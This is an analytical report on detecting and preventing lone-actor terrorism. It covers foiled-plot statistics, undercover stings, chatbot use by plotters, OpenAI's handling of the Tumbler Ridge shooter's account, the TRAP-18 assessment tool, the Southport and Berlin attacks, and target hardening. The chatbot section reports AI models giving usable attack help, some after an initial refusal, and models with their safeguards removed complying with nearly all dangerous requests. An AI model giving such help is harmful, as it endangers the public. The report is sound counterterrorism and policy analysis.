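Strom and colleagues collected 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009 that were meant to kill people or destroy critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 68. The table sorts the foiled plots by the first clue.

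| First clue | Foiled plots out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Link to a known terrorist, or an earlier nonviolent terrorist act | 17 |
| Tip from the public about a specific plot | 12 |
| Plotter approached an undercover agent or informant | 12 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 |
| Plotter sought partners online | 3 |
| Plotter threatened the target directly | 2 |

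Members of the public supplied the first clue in 20 cases, state and local police in 15, federal law enforcement in 20 and intelligence agencies in 13. The New Zealand inquiry into the Christchurch attack appears to have drawn on this study when it credited local police or the public with discovering 80 percent of disrupted plots. That figure includes the federal cases, and the share without them is 51 percent.

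Some of the signs that police look for hardest were of little use in uncovering plots. Only one plot was discovered through a report of somebody apparently scouting a target, and none through a report of stockpiled weapons or materials, although investigators often found stockpiles once they had another reason to search. Combining information from separate investigations or databases, which commentators call "connecting the dots," triggered a full investigation in only three cases.

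The table is an imperfect guide to lone actors because it covers plots of every size. Individuals were responsible for 35 of the 86 plots and carried out nearly 30 percent of their plots, while groups carried out 16 percent of theirs. Individuals therefore account for about 25 of the 68 foiled plots, well under half. Some of the other plots came to light because a conspirator's associate talked or because police were already watching somebody involved, and a man working alone has fewer associates who could expose him in these ways. The study also relied on public sources, so it probably misses plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret, as the researchers acknowledge.

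Two other American reviews have similar findings. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, found that the authorities usually stop plots after getting very precise information about them, most often through ground-level domestic police and intelligence work. He contrasts this with the popular picture of a brilliant analyst piecing together subtle clues.

In 2014 Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, reviewed how investigations of 225 terrorism cases since September 11 had begun. According to PBS, traditional methods started 59.6 percent of them, while all NSA surveillance accounted for 7.5 percent and the bulk telephone records for 1.8 percent. The traditional category combines community tips with informants and targeted intelligence operations, so it does not measure tips alone. These percentages do not account for about a third of the cases.

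The European figures are very different. CLAT credited intelligence work with most interventions against religiously inspired plotters, while chance helped to expose many right-wing ones. Some of the gap between Europe and the United States may come from what the researchers counted. Strom and colleagues recorded who noticed the first clue, whereas CLAT might describe an operation that began with a mother's phone call as intelligence-led.

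The difference between the two kinds of European plotter is harder to explain away, and it suggests that security services depend on luck or bystanders where they have few informants and watch few suspects. Both American counts are also old, and neither covers the years when plotters began consulting chatbots.

### Giving a lone plotter an accomplice

Undercover work can create the communications that a solitary plot lacks. Suppose a man asks online for help getting explosives. An officer or informant answers, poses as a sympathizer and records what the man says about his target. The agent may then supply a fake bomb, and police arrest the man when he tries to use it. In the model of exposure described earlier, the operation adds a link that the authorities are certain to see.

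Undercover operations work against people who want help. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came when a would-be attacker asked an undercover agent or informant to take part. Such operations are best suited to men who have tried and failed to recruit partners, as several lone actors have. They would have done little against Anders Behring Breivik, who did not look for help.

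Critics object that some undercover operations create the plots they stop. In American law, a defendant can claim entrapment if the government induced him to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. The claim is especially serious with lone plotters because many of them are incompetent or isolated. An agent may supply the weapon, technical skill, company and confidence, and lacking these may be all that kept the man from attacking. Many harmless people have at some time expressed a desire to hurt others, so a persistent informant could easily find somebody who talks about violence.

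In the well-known "Newburgh Four" case, an FBI informant offered James Cromitie, a poor man from Newburgh, New York, $250,000 to take part in an attack, and Cromitie brought in three others. A jury rejected their entrapment defense in 2010. In 2023 the trial judge ordered the early release of three of the men and sharply criticized the government's part in the plot.

Defenders of the practice reply that the police cannot safely wait to see whether a man asking for explosives finds a real supplier. He might also give up on bombs and use a knife, which requires no supplier. An agent can make sure the bomb will not go off and give the suspect chances to back out.

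Both sides have a point, and the most useful evidence is what the suspect did before he met the agent. If he had already chosen a target and started looking for weapons, he would probably have found a real accomplice or attacked alone without the agent. If he had only talked, nobody can know whether he would have gone further. The distinction also matters for statistics on foiled plots. Strom and colleagues left out hoaxes and suspects whom courts later acquitted, but a conviction does not prove that an attack would have happened without the agent.

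Heavy use of informants could also reduce the number of voluntary tips. People who suspect that the police have planted informants among them have less reason to trust an officer with concerns about a friend.

### Chatbots as helpers

A plotter can now ask a chatbot for advice. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, a 2026 study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, opens with the case of a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

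Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of their services, identified 30 AI-assisted cases with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). That toll includes everyone killed in attacks where somebody used AI, whether or not the AI made any difference.

One of the deadliest cases on the list is the November 2025 car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed at least a dozen people. The "in-house engineer" of an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. But the cell may not have needed ChatGPT, since it already had an engineer and he might have learned enough from the videos.

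Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 AI models with almost 2,500 prompts and judged whether the answers went beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. About a third of the answers contained usable help. Some models refused almost 90 percent of the requests outright, while one leading product refused fewer than half. Some answers began with a refusal or warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. Homeland Security Newswire reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, plans for terrorist attacks that the office judged viable.

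These tests show that the safeguards are weak, but not how much the answers would help an amateur, because judging a written answer is much easier than building a device from it. Homeland Security Newswire also describes better evidence about practice, from interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said that the group had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its security. One former commander said that learning by trial and error could be fatal.

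Boko Haram has weapons, money and experienced fighters, so its gains may not carry over to a lone actor. But a lone actor who gets stuck on a downloaded manual has nobody but a chatbot to ask. So far, there is little public proof that chatbots have made incapable plotters capable.

### Chatbots as witnesses

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack also discloses the plan to the company that runs the chatbot. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that recent cases expose a "critical detection gap." Its examples include the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California, a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. If a plotter confides in a chatbot instead of friends or relatives, the company is the only possible bystander, and it has hundreds of millions of other users.

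After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator to flag worrying activity to its staff. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), it uses an automated system that assesses what users are doing and creates an alert when someone seems to be moving toward violence.

ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. At the earlier example's base rate of two per million, 1,600 of them would be planning an attack. A monitor that caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged one harmless user in 10,000 would produce 1,440 correct alerts and about 80,000 false ones. The company therefore needs people to read the flagged conversations. These reviewers have more information than most analysts of public posts, because users may tell a chatbot exactly what they want to do.

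### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. The shooting may not count as terrorism under definitions that require an ideological motive, but it is the clearest public case of a chatbot company detecting an attacker before the attack.

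O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's actions in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

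In an earlier statement, OpenAI had confirmed that staff considered a referral and decided against it (CP24, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of the company, adds that some of them wanted to call the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. A Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

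O'Leary's letter does not describe the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge from it whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence. The rule was also a poor fit for the problem. A threshold of imminent danger suits cases where someone announces an attack for the next day, but Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, and many lone actors who reveal their intentions also do so long before they act.

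By banning the account, OpenAI also lost its best view of what she did next, and it didn't warn anyone who could have kept watching her. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but discovered her second account only after her name became public.

A referral from OpenAI might not have prevented the shooting, because police might not have acted on it. But local police already knew of other worrying behavior by Van Rootselaar, according to Mother Jones (2026), and a referral would have given them a second, independent reason for concern, which investigations often lack.

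### New reporting rules and their costs

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. O'Leary writes that the criteria now cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence but hasn't mentioned the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. She says the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had been in place. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated system.

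The letter dates some of these changes to "several months ago," and Global News asked OpenAI when it had made them. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to old cases and might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. In March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon, who evidently saw the same problem, had asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

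These are a company's promises, and OpenAI could change its criteria again. According to The Logic, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate through two planned bills on privacy and online harms if the company did not act quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national reporting threshold for AI companies. He also described the April apology to the town by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "grossly insufficient."

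A legal duty to report would have drawbacks. OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The argument is self-serving, since OpenAI had just failed to report a killer, but it is also true. Many people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on, and some would stop if they expected a visit from the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prefers making companies more open about their practices. Publishing thresholds and referral numbers would let outsiders see how companies make these decisions, but it would not by itself get a warning to the police.

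How the duty is designed matters as much as whether it exists. If the law punished companies for staying silent but never for reporting too much, they would pass on anything doubtful, like the analysts whom Strom and colleagues interviewed. If OpenAI sent the police all the alerts in the example above, more than 98 percent of them would concern harmless people. A narrower duty, to report users who describe an intention to attack, and only after a trained person has read the conversation, would give officers a list short enough to work through.

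A duty of this kind would not reach a plotter who runs a model on his own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Tech Against Terrorism tested two open models with their safeguards removed. The models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the dangerous requests, and nobody can withdraw the copies already in circulation.

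## Behavioral threat assessment and the step from warning to action

Once a report reaches the police, somebody has to decide whether the person it names is dangerous and what to do about him. Behavioral threat assessment means judging from a person's conduct whether he is moving toward violence, and then managing the case. Police, prisons, mental health services and counterterrorism agencies use versions of it. It suits lone actors because assessors can study a person's behavior whether or not he has accomplices.

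### How a team works through a case

The method assumes that attackers rarely act on impulse. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, describe terrorist attacks as almost always the end of a pathway. Typically a man has a grievance, adopts a cause that seems to justify violence, and later begins to research and prepare an attack. A team looks for movement along that pathway:

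1. Members gather information. They interview the person, his relatives and his friends, read his public posts and check police, employment and military records.
2. They look for change, such as a man who used to complain about a group and now collects weapons or studies earlier attackers.
3. They judge how urgent the case is.
4. They choose measures, which range from a regular review of the file to psychiatric treatment, a safety plan for a school or workplace, or compulsory admission to a hospital.
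5. They reassess, because a lost job or a new weapon can change the picture within days.

Unlike threat assessment, traditional violence risk assessment estimates a person's risk at one point in time, starting from how often people in his group commit violence. Guldimann and Meloy say that attacks are too rare to predict accurately, and they compare threat assessment to public health in a pandemic, when doctors protect vulnerable patients without predicting which of them will fall ill. The comparison is useful, but it flatters threat assessment, because most patients are glad of the protection, while a visit from counterterrorism police can lead to an innocent man losing his job.

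### Professional judgment and actuarial scores

With an actuarial scale, the assessor gives points for fixed items, such as age and past convictions, and then looks up the reoffending rate of earlier offenders with the same total. In structured professional judgment, the assessor also goes through a fixed list, to avoid overlooking anything important, but decides personally how high the risk is.

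Most tools for assessing the risk of violent extremism use structured judgment. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies that tested six tools, of which only the German *Der Screener – Islamismus* was actuarial. They give several reasons why researchers distrust actuarial scores in this field, including the low base rate and the lack of comparisons with harmless people. A single score could also mix up the different factors that may lead people to hold radical views, join a group and attack someone. These objections are sound, but they also apply to structured judgment, because someone still has to choose which items assessors consider.

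### The 18 items of TRAP-18

Researchers have studied the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, more than any other tool of its kind. J. Reid Meloy, an American forensic psychologist, developed it with lone actors in mind. An assessor marks each of its 18 items as present or absent. Eight are proximal warning behaviors, which may show that the danger is growing, and ten are distal characteristics, which usually appear earlier and last longer.

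| Type | Item | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal | Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
| Proximal | Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life suffer |
| Proximal | Identification | Seeing himself as a warrior or an agent of a cause, or identifying with past attackers |
| Proximal | Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apart from the planned attack, often to test himself |
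| Proximal | Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target |
| Proximal | Leakage | Telling a third party that he intends to attack |
| Proximal | Last resort | Signs that he feels he must act violently and soon |
| Proximal | Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police |
| Distal | Personal grievance and moral outrage | A loss he blames on others, combined with anger on behalf of a group |
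| Distal | Framed by an ideology | Beliefs that justify the violence |
| Distal | Failure to affiliate | Rejection by a group he wanted to join |
| Distal | Dependence on the virtual community | Discussing his extreme beliefs with others online |
| Distal | Thwarting of occupational goals | A major setback in his career |
| Distal | Changes in thinking and emotion | More absolute opinions, and contempt or disgust in place of argument |
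| Distal | Failure of sexually intimate pair bonding | No lasting intimate relationship |
| Distal | Mental disorder | A major disorder, now or in the past |
| Distal | Creativity and innovation | A plan that uses new tactics |
| Distal | Criminal violence | Earlier planned violence, such as armed robbery |

The tool has no cutoff score. Guldimann and Meloy suggest that the team monitor and regularly review a case if the person shows only distal characteristics. They consider a single proximal behavior enough for active management, which means interviews, record checks and protective measures.

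They add an exception for a man who has a grievance with moral outrage, an ideology and a change in thinking and emotion. They think active management is probably warranted in his case even if he shows no proximal behavior. The exception may help catch some dangerous people earlier, but those three items could also describe many angry political activists.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a college tells the police about Mark, who is 23 and has just lost an engineering apprenticeship. He blames immigrants, talks every night in a far-right chat group, and has gone from arguing with classmates to lecturing them about traitors. The assessor marks five distal items: grievance, ideology, occupational setback, online community and changed thinking. Under the basic rule Mark needs only monitoring, but under the exception somebody should interview him, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about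 what to do.

Three weeks later, Mark's mother tells the team that he has bought a hunting knife. A cousin says Mark has started walking past a mosque and has said the people inside will "get what's coming." The knife and the walks may be pathway behavior, and the remark may be leakage. The team now has to act, so officers interview Mark, ask his family about other weapons and speak to people at the mosque.

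Mark's answers matter more than how many boxes the assessor has ticked. If he hunts with his uncle and passes the mosque on his way to a new job, only the remark is still worrying. If he lies about both, the team has good reason to look for evidence of a crime. The officers check again a month later, and if he has settled into the job and left the chat group, they can reduce their involvement.

TRAP-18 helps the team ask sensible questions and notice when the answers change, but they can't use it to determine whether Mark would have attacked anyone. As Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge, professionals who intervene usually won't find out what would have happened if they hadn't.

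### What the validation studies tested

Researchers first check whether two people who assess the same case reach the same answers. They often measure this with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Guldimann and Meloy report a mean kappa of about 0.90 for two raters who coded 22 European attackers, and 0.76 in Challacombe and Lucas's study of 58 Americans.

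Those raters were researchers with ample time. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues had to turn to other tools for evidence from practice. Two researchers who used ERG22+, a British tool, on 50 cases reached a kappa of 0.93, but when 33 trained practitioners used it on two cases, agreement fell to 0.47 for one and 0.59 for the other. Eight practitioners using *Der Screener* reached 0.80. The studies they reviewed included no comparable field test of TRAP-18.

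Böckler and colleagues, Challacombe and Lucas, Fernández García-Andrade and colleagues, and Goodwill and Meloy each examined whether people who show more TRAP-18 items are more likely to attack. They compared the number of items in people who had and had not committed extremist violence. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship between the number of items and violence, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

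| Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Böckler and colleagues | 80 Islamist extremists | 0.64 |
| Challacombe and Lucas | 58 American sovereign citizens, who reject the government's authority | 0.65 |
| Fernández García-Andrade and colleagues | 44 homeless people with severe mental illness | 0.82 |
| Goodwill and Meloy | 33 attackers and 23 people of concern whom the authorities had managed | 0.21 |

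Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues pooled the four results and got a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.79. That is suspiciously high, since HCR-20, a well-established tool for assessing violence in psychiatric settings, has a correlation of about 0.40. The highest figure in the table depends on two violent people, who both scored above the other 42. The lowest comes from the study that most resembles a team's real problem, which is telling attackers from other people who had already worried the authorities. That correlation is too weak to rule out chance.

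In all four studies, the researchers coded cases after the outcomes were known, so none of the studies tested prediction. Guldimann and Meloy call the tool's predictive validity "promising", but Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, whose search ran to the end of 2021, found no study of any tool that had assessed people first and then followed them to see what they did. Meloy is also a developer of the tool, and he and Guldimann themselves warn of bias when developers test their own instrument.

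Most of the TRAP-18 studies also relied on public sources. Brugh and colleagues coded 77 Islamist cases from such sources and could not score about half the items in an average case. Public sources can also distort comparisons. Meloy and Gill compared 67 lone actors who carried out their attacks with 44 whom the authorities stopped, and found detectable pathway behavior in 72 percent of the attackers and 93 percent of those stopped. This gap more likely arises because police stop the plots they can see than because preparation makes people less dangerous.

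A proper trial would be difficult because attacks are rare and because a team that finds warning signs cannot ethically wait to see what happens. If the team intervenes and no attack follows, no one can tell whether it prevented one or responded to a false alarm. Researchers could still give assessors old case files with the outcomes removed, including many on people who never hurt anyone. Until someone does this on a large scale, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues seem right to advise using the tools as checklists and never as the only basis for an important security decision.

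### Southport and the missing ideology

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in northwest England. He injured ten other people, according to *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* (Jacques, 2026). Between 2019 and 2021 his schools had referred him three times to Prevent, the British government's program for stopping people from becoming terrorists.

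Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, explains how referrals to Prevent work. Counterterrorism police check their records, and a case officer assesses the referral. With a supervisor's approval, the officer either closes the case or gathers more information. If the case then looks suitable, the police send it to Channel, a panel of local agencies that can offer mentoring and other help. In 2023–24 the police judged that 87 percent of the people referred were unsuitable for Channel, and directed most of them to other services.

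After the 2019 referral, an assessor recommended gathering more information about Rudakubana. The police managed his case briefly but never did so, and Anderson thinks they should have. Early in 2021 his former school passed on a pupil's concern about his Instagram posts. According to a Southport Inquiry exhibit, the case officer decided that the posts had nothing to do with terrorism or domestic extremism and closed the case in February. In April a teacher reported that he had looked up a London bomb during a lesson and seemed passionately interested in the IRA and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The officer concluded that other services were meeting his needs and closed the case after 11 days.

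Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack* (2025) announced the publication of an official review of these decisions. The local Prevent team had concluded that Rudakubana was not in danger of radicalization, according to The MJ, a local government magazine. The reviewers thought his obsession with extreme violence and his repeated referrals should have counted even though he lacked an ideology.

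Other agencies had information that should have worried them more. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, found that Rudakubana had posed a high risk of violence to others since October 2019. Information from that month indicated that he meant to use a knife he had been taking to school. He later attacked someone at the school with a hockey stick. A forensic mental health service closed his case in March 2020 without a structured assessment of that risk. Police officers repeatedly assumed that their job was finished once they had told another agency about him.

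Fulford described a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closures. In his view, the most important finding of the inquiry's first phase was that no agency took responsibility for the risk. He also found that, given what they ought to have known, the police should have sent Rudakubana to a Channel panel on all three occasions.

TRAP-18 might have drawn attention to the right facts about Rudakubana. A stated intention to use a knife is leakage, and a first assault can be novel aggression, so the rule would have called for active management whether or not he had an ideology. But he was about 13 at the first referral. None of the studies that Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed included children or adolescents, and nobody knows how often a troubled boy who shows these signs goes on to kill.

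It is also uncertain what Channel would have achieved. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that if the police had sent the Southport attacker there, "we would be in a different position today" (Parallel Parliament, *Southport Inquiry Debate*, 2026). The other case in Anderson's report gives reason for doubt, because Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the member of Parliament Sir David Amess in 2021, did reach Channel after his school referred him in 2014. He hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and nobody arranged the further meetings that the police had ordered. Anderson could not be sure that even a well-run program would have stopped him.

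A missed arrest in March 2022 is more persuasive. Rudakubana was caught carrying a knife on a bus, and the inquiry found that officers would have arrested him had they known his history. They would then have found an al-Qaeda manual and seeds for making the poison ricin, as reported in V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*. Channel depends on consent, and Rudakubana was increasingly avoiding anyone who tried to help him. An arrest would have given the police powers that did not depend on his cooperation, as well as evidence of preparation.

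The UK government has since introduced a new assessment framework, closer oversight of repeat referrals and a rule that a senior officer must approve the closure of a case. These changes should make it harder to dismiss each report separately. They do not settle who should manage a dangerous person who falls outside Prevent, which Mahmood has left to the inquiry's second phase.

### Berlin and a suspect everyone knew

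German police were already monitoring Abdul Ballout, the Berlin Pride attacker of July 2026, as a *Gefährder*, their term for a person they consider capable of serious politically motivated violence. They had known of him since 2022, according to Euronews (2026). Prosecutors said that he posted banned Islamic State propaganda twice in June 2024 and allegedly tried to reach Syria the following year (The Jerusalem Post summarizes their account).

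He was still able to rent the van, and after crashing it he attacked people with a machete. He killed a 65-year-old woman and injured 31 people, according to *Bridging Warning and Response*, an article in the American counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*.

*Bridging Warning and Response* calls the attack "less an intelligence failure than a structural failure of response." The authorities knew that Ballout had twice tried to join the Islamic State, and he had two recent convictions that carried prison sentences. According to the article, courts, police and deradicalization workers did not respond in proportion to the danger, which the police had correctly identified.

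After the deadly Berlin Pride attack, many Germans wanted to know why the suspect was free at all (Dazio and Moulson, *Questions mount after deadly Berlin Pride attack*, 2026). He had recently left prison, according to Long War Journal's *Suspect in deadly Berlin Pride attack pledged allegiance to Islamic State* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Peter Neumann, a terrorism expert at King's College London, blamed lenient laws and noted that German prison sentences are short compared with those in France and Britain.

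The authorities also had a late warning. A court had assigned Ballout to the Violence Prevention Network, an organization that counsels extremists. Its director told DW that Ballout showed no willingness to change, and DW's *Was the Berlin Pride attack inevitable?* (2026) reports that days before the attack her staff had judged him unfit for counseling. In threat assessment, that decision should prompt an immediate review of the case, because the team has lost one of its main ways of managing it.

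The article's diagnosis is mostly right, but it makes the remedy sound simpler than it is. Police knew Ballout was dangerous. Nothing made public so far shows they knew about the van, the date or the target, so in that narrower sense they did lack intelligence. Without it, they could have stopped him only by keeping him in custody or under constant surveillance.

*Bridging Warning and Response* also places the case in a decade-long pattern of German leniency toward jihadists. A list of attacks by people whom courts treated leniently can't show how often leniency fails, because it leaves out those who were treated leniently and hurt nobody. As a rough comparison, ACLED, which collects data on political violence, reports that 13 percent of former Islamist terrorism convicts in France later received new prison sentences for terrorism-related offenses. Holding all of them longer would therefore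 detain almost seven people who received no such sentence for each one who did, and many of the new offenses were probably not attacks. The additional detention would be a real harm, though some voters would accept it and a court may have other good reasons for a long sentence.

### What limits action against a known suspect

Following one suspect around the clock would take about 34 officers, assuming eight are needed at a time, in three shifts a day, and each officer works five shifts a week. Fifty suspects would take almost 1,700. The actual demand in Europe is unknown because, as Euronews found, there is no EU-wide register or official estimate of how many people with terrorist links the authorities are monitoring. Each country sets its own thresholds.

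Even constant surveillance may not prevent an attack. *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence* (Brooks and Barry-Walsh, 2022) describes the case of Ahamed Samsudeen, an Islamic State supporter in New Zealand. He left custody in July 2021 after three years, and police followed him around the clock because they feared an attack. That September he walked into an Auckland supermarket, took a knife from a shelf and stabbed seven people. Officers shot him dead within minutes, and all seven survived. The surveillance probably saved lives, but he had made no visible preparation that would have let officers intervene sooner.

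Authorities also had no legal grounds left to hold Samsudeen. A court had sentenced him for possessing propaganda and failing to comply with a search, and he had already served his time. Governments can criminalize possessing more kinds of material, or allow detention for what a person may do later, but either change would also affect many people who would never carry out an attack.

Laws and programs designed for terrorism are hard to apply when a person's motive is unclear. Four months before Samsudeen's attack, Luke Lambert took knives from a supermarket shelf in Dunedin and wounded four people. Officials called Samsudeen a terrorist but treated Lambert's attack as random. Brooks and Barry-Walsh argue that services should look for grievance and fixation in both kinds of case and worry less about whether to label them terrorism. Anderson similarly thinks Prevent should continue to accept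 people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no fixed ideology.

Accepting people with a morbid interest in violence but no terrorist ideology would have helped with Rudakubana, but many more people have that interest than have a terrorist ideology and a plan. A wider program would probably find more future attackers and produce a larger share of false positives. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* notes that there is no single view on whether Rudakubana's case was unique, so it is hard to say how many similar attackers a wider program would reach.

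### The civil-liberties objection

Many people object to this approach because it allows the state to investigate people who have committed no crime. The *Prevent Learning Review* by Prevent Watch, a campaign group critical of Prevent, calls the recommendations that followed Southport misleading. It disputes the claims that police should have considered Rudakubana's three referrals together and that the referrals justified moving him to Channel.

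Prevent's referral figures partly support the objection. Police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026). About 12,850 cases reached a Channel panel, and some 5,700 people agreed to take part. More than 50,000 referrals therefore went no further within Prevent, although some of those people needed other help. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues warn that overestimating someone's risk can lead to stigma, needless surveillance, longer sentences and harmful treatment. Schoolchildren could suffer much of this harm, as could Muslims if teachers find their opinions more alarming than other people's.

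The number of referrals is also less informative than it seems. Three reports from one anxious teacher about the same remark are hardly more useful than one. Rudakubana's referrals were more informative together because they described different behavior over about 18 months.

Meloy responds to the privacy objection in Justice Trends by arguing that services must respect constitutional rights, but that an imminent risk of violence usually overrides privacy. Few people would disagree in the case of a man on his way to a mosque with a gun. The argument is much less useful for cases like Rudakubana, whose last referral came more than three years before the attack, or Ballout, whose plan was unclear even though his intentions were clear.

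The measure should depend on the strength of the evidence. Suppose one in 100 people whom a team assesses is dangerous. Interviewing all 100 gives 99 harmless people an unpleasant hour, while detaining all 100 takes a year of freedom from each of those 99 if the detention lasts a year. Weak evidence can therefore justify a conversation, an offer of help and a later check by a named official, but detention needs proof of a crime or of preparation for one. In Rudakubana's case, agencies mostly failed to use the milder measures, and they could have done much more with little restriction of anyone's liberty. Ballout, however, had already refused help, and the measures that might have stopped him were expensive, coercive or both.

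## Hardening targets and restricting weapons and materials

Protective measures do not depend on identifying the attacker, so working alone does not help a plotter get past them. A strong enough bollard would have stopped Abdul Ballout's van in Berlin whether or not the police knew about him. Barriers and searches keep attackers away from the people they want to hurt, and controls on guns and chemicals deny them the means to hurt many people. Armed guards, evacuation plans and first aid limit the harm once an attack has started.

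None of these measures has to be close to perfect. If each one independently cut expected deaths by 30 percent, all three together would cut them by about 66 percent, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34. False positives also do little harm. A guard who searches a harmless man's bag delays him by a minute, while a counterterrorism investigation of the same man could take weeks and cause him to lose his job.

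The case for hardening targets and restricting weapons and materials rests much more on logic than on evidence. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism strategies.

### Barriers and searches

Researchers have studied airport screening more closely than most protective measures. American airports installed metal detectors and tightened passenger searches in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a U.S. government site that rates crime-prevention programs, describes a 2006 meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of these changes. Hijackings fell by a statistically significant amount, about six per unit of time. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and none tested measures introduced after 2001.

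Airports are easier to protect than city streets because every passenger has to go through a few doors and a hijacker has to get on the plane, while people arrive on a street from every direction. Barriers can still keep vehicles out, but the evidence for them comes mostly from single incidents. The Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), an assessment of what a new British security law would cost and achieve, credits the barriers around the Houses of Parliament with ending a 2018 attack and preventing further harm. In March 2017, another attacker had killed five people in Westminster with a vehicle and a knife. The barriers very likely helped, but two attacks by different men are a poor basis for estimating how many lives they saved.

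In the FBI's study of lone offenders, 79 percent of the attackers chose soft targets with no or minimal security, according to HSToday. That figure cannot show whether security deters attackers unless we also know how many possible targets had security, and most places have little. If 95 percent of possible targets were unprotected, the protected 5 percent received 21 percent of the attacks, or about four times their share. Even that would not mean that guards attract attackers, because the places extremists hate most, such as government offices, often have guards for that reason.

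Deterrence is hard to measure for other reasons too. *Evaluation approaches for the protection of venues and public spaces from terrorism*, from the British security research center CREST, explains that evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the protection. Terrorists may also count a failed attack as a success if it brings publicity and frightens people, so a barrier can save everyone behind it without discouraging the next attacker.

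### The missing barrier in New Orleans

Early on 1 January 2025, a 42-year-old Army veteran drove a rented truck with an ISIS flag into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. Fifteen people died, including the driver. On 6 December, the FBI had warned police forces to prepare for vehicle attacks on outdoor holiday crowds, according to MS NOW.

New Orleans had recognized the danger years earlier and installed movable bollards on Bourbon Street. They worked badly, and the city was replacing them that winter before hosting the Super Bowl. On New Year's Eve the police parked a car across the roadway instead, and the attacker drove around it on the sidewalk.

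How often a barrier is in place matters as well as how heavy a truck it can stop, which is what planners tend to ask about. A barrier that stops 95 percent of vehicles but is up only 80 percent of the time will stop 76 percent of attacks that come at random times. It will do worse against an attacker who visits first and picks a night when it is down. Whatever replaces the barrier while it is down also has to block the same area. In New Orleans, a parked car blocked only the lane it stood in, and the sidewalk was wide enough for a truck.

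### Guns and explosive ingredients

An attacker who needs a gun or a bomb usually has to get it, or its ingredients, from someone else. A supplier or service the attacker must use is a chokepoint if it can refuse, record or report the transaction. The main examples are gun dealers and chemical suppliers. European Union rules restrict public sales of some chemicals used in homemade bombs and require sellers to report suspicious transactions.

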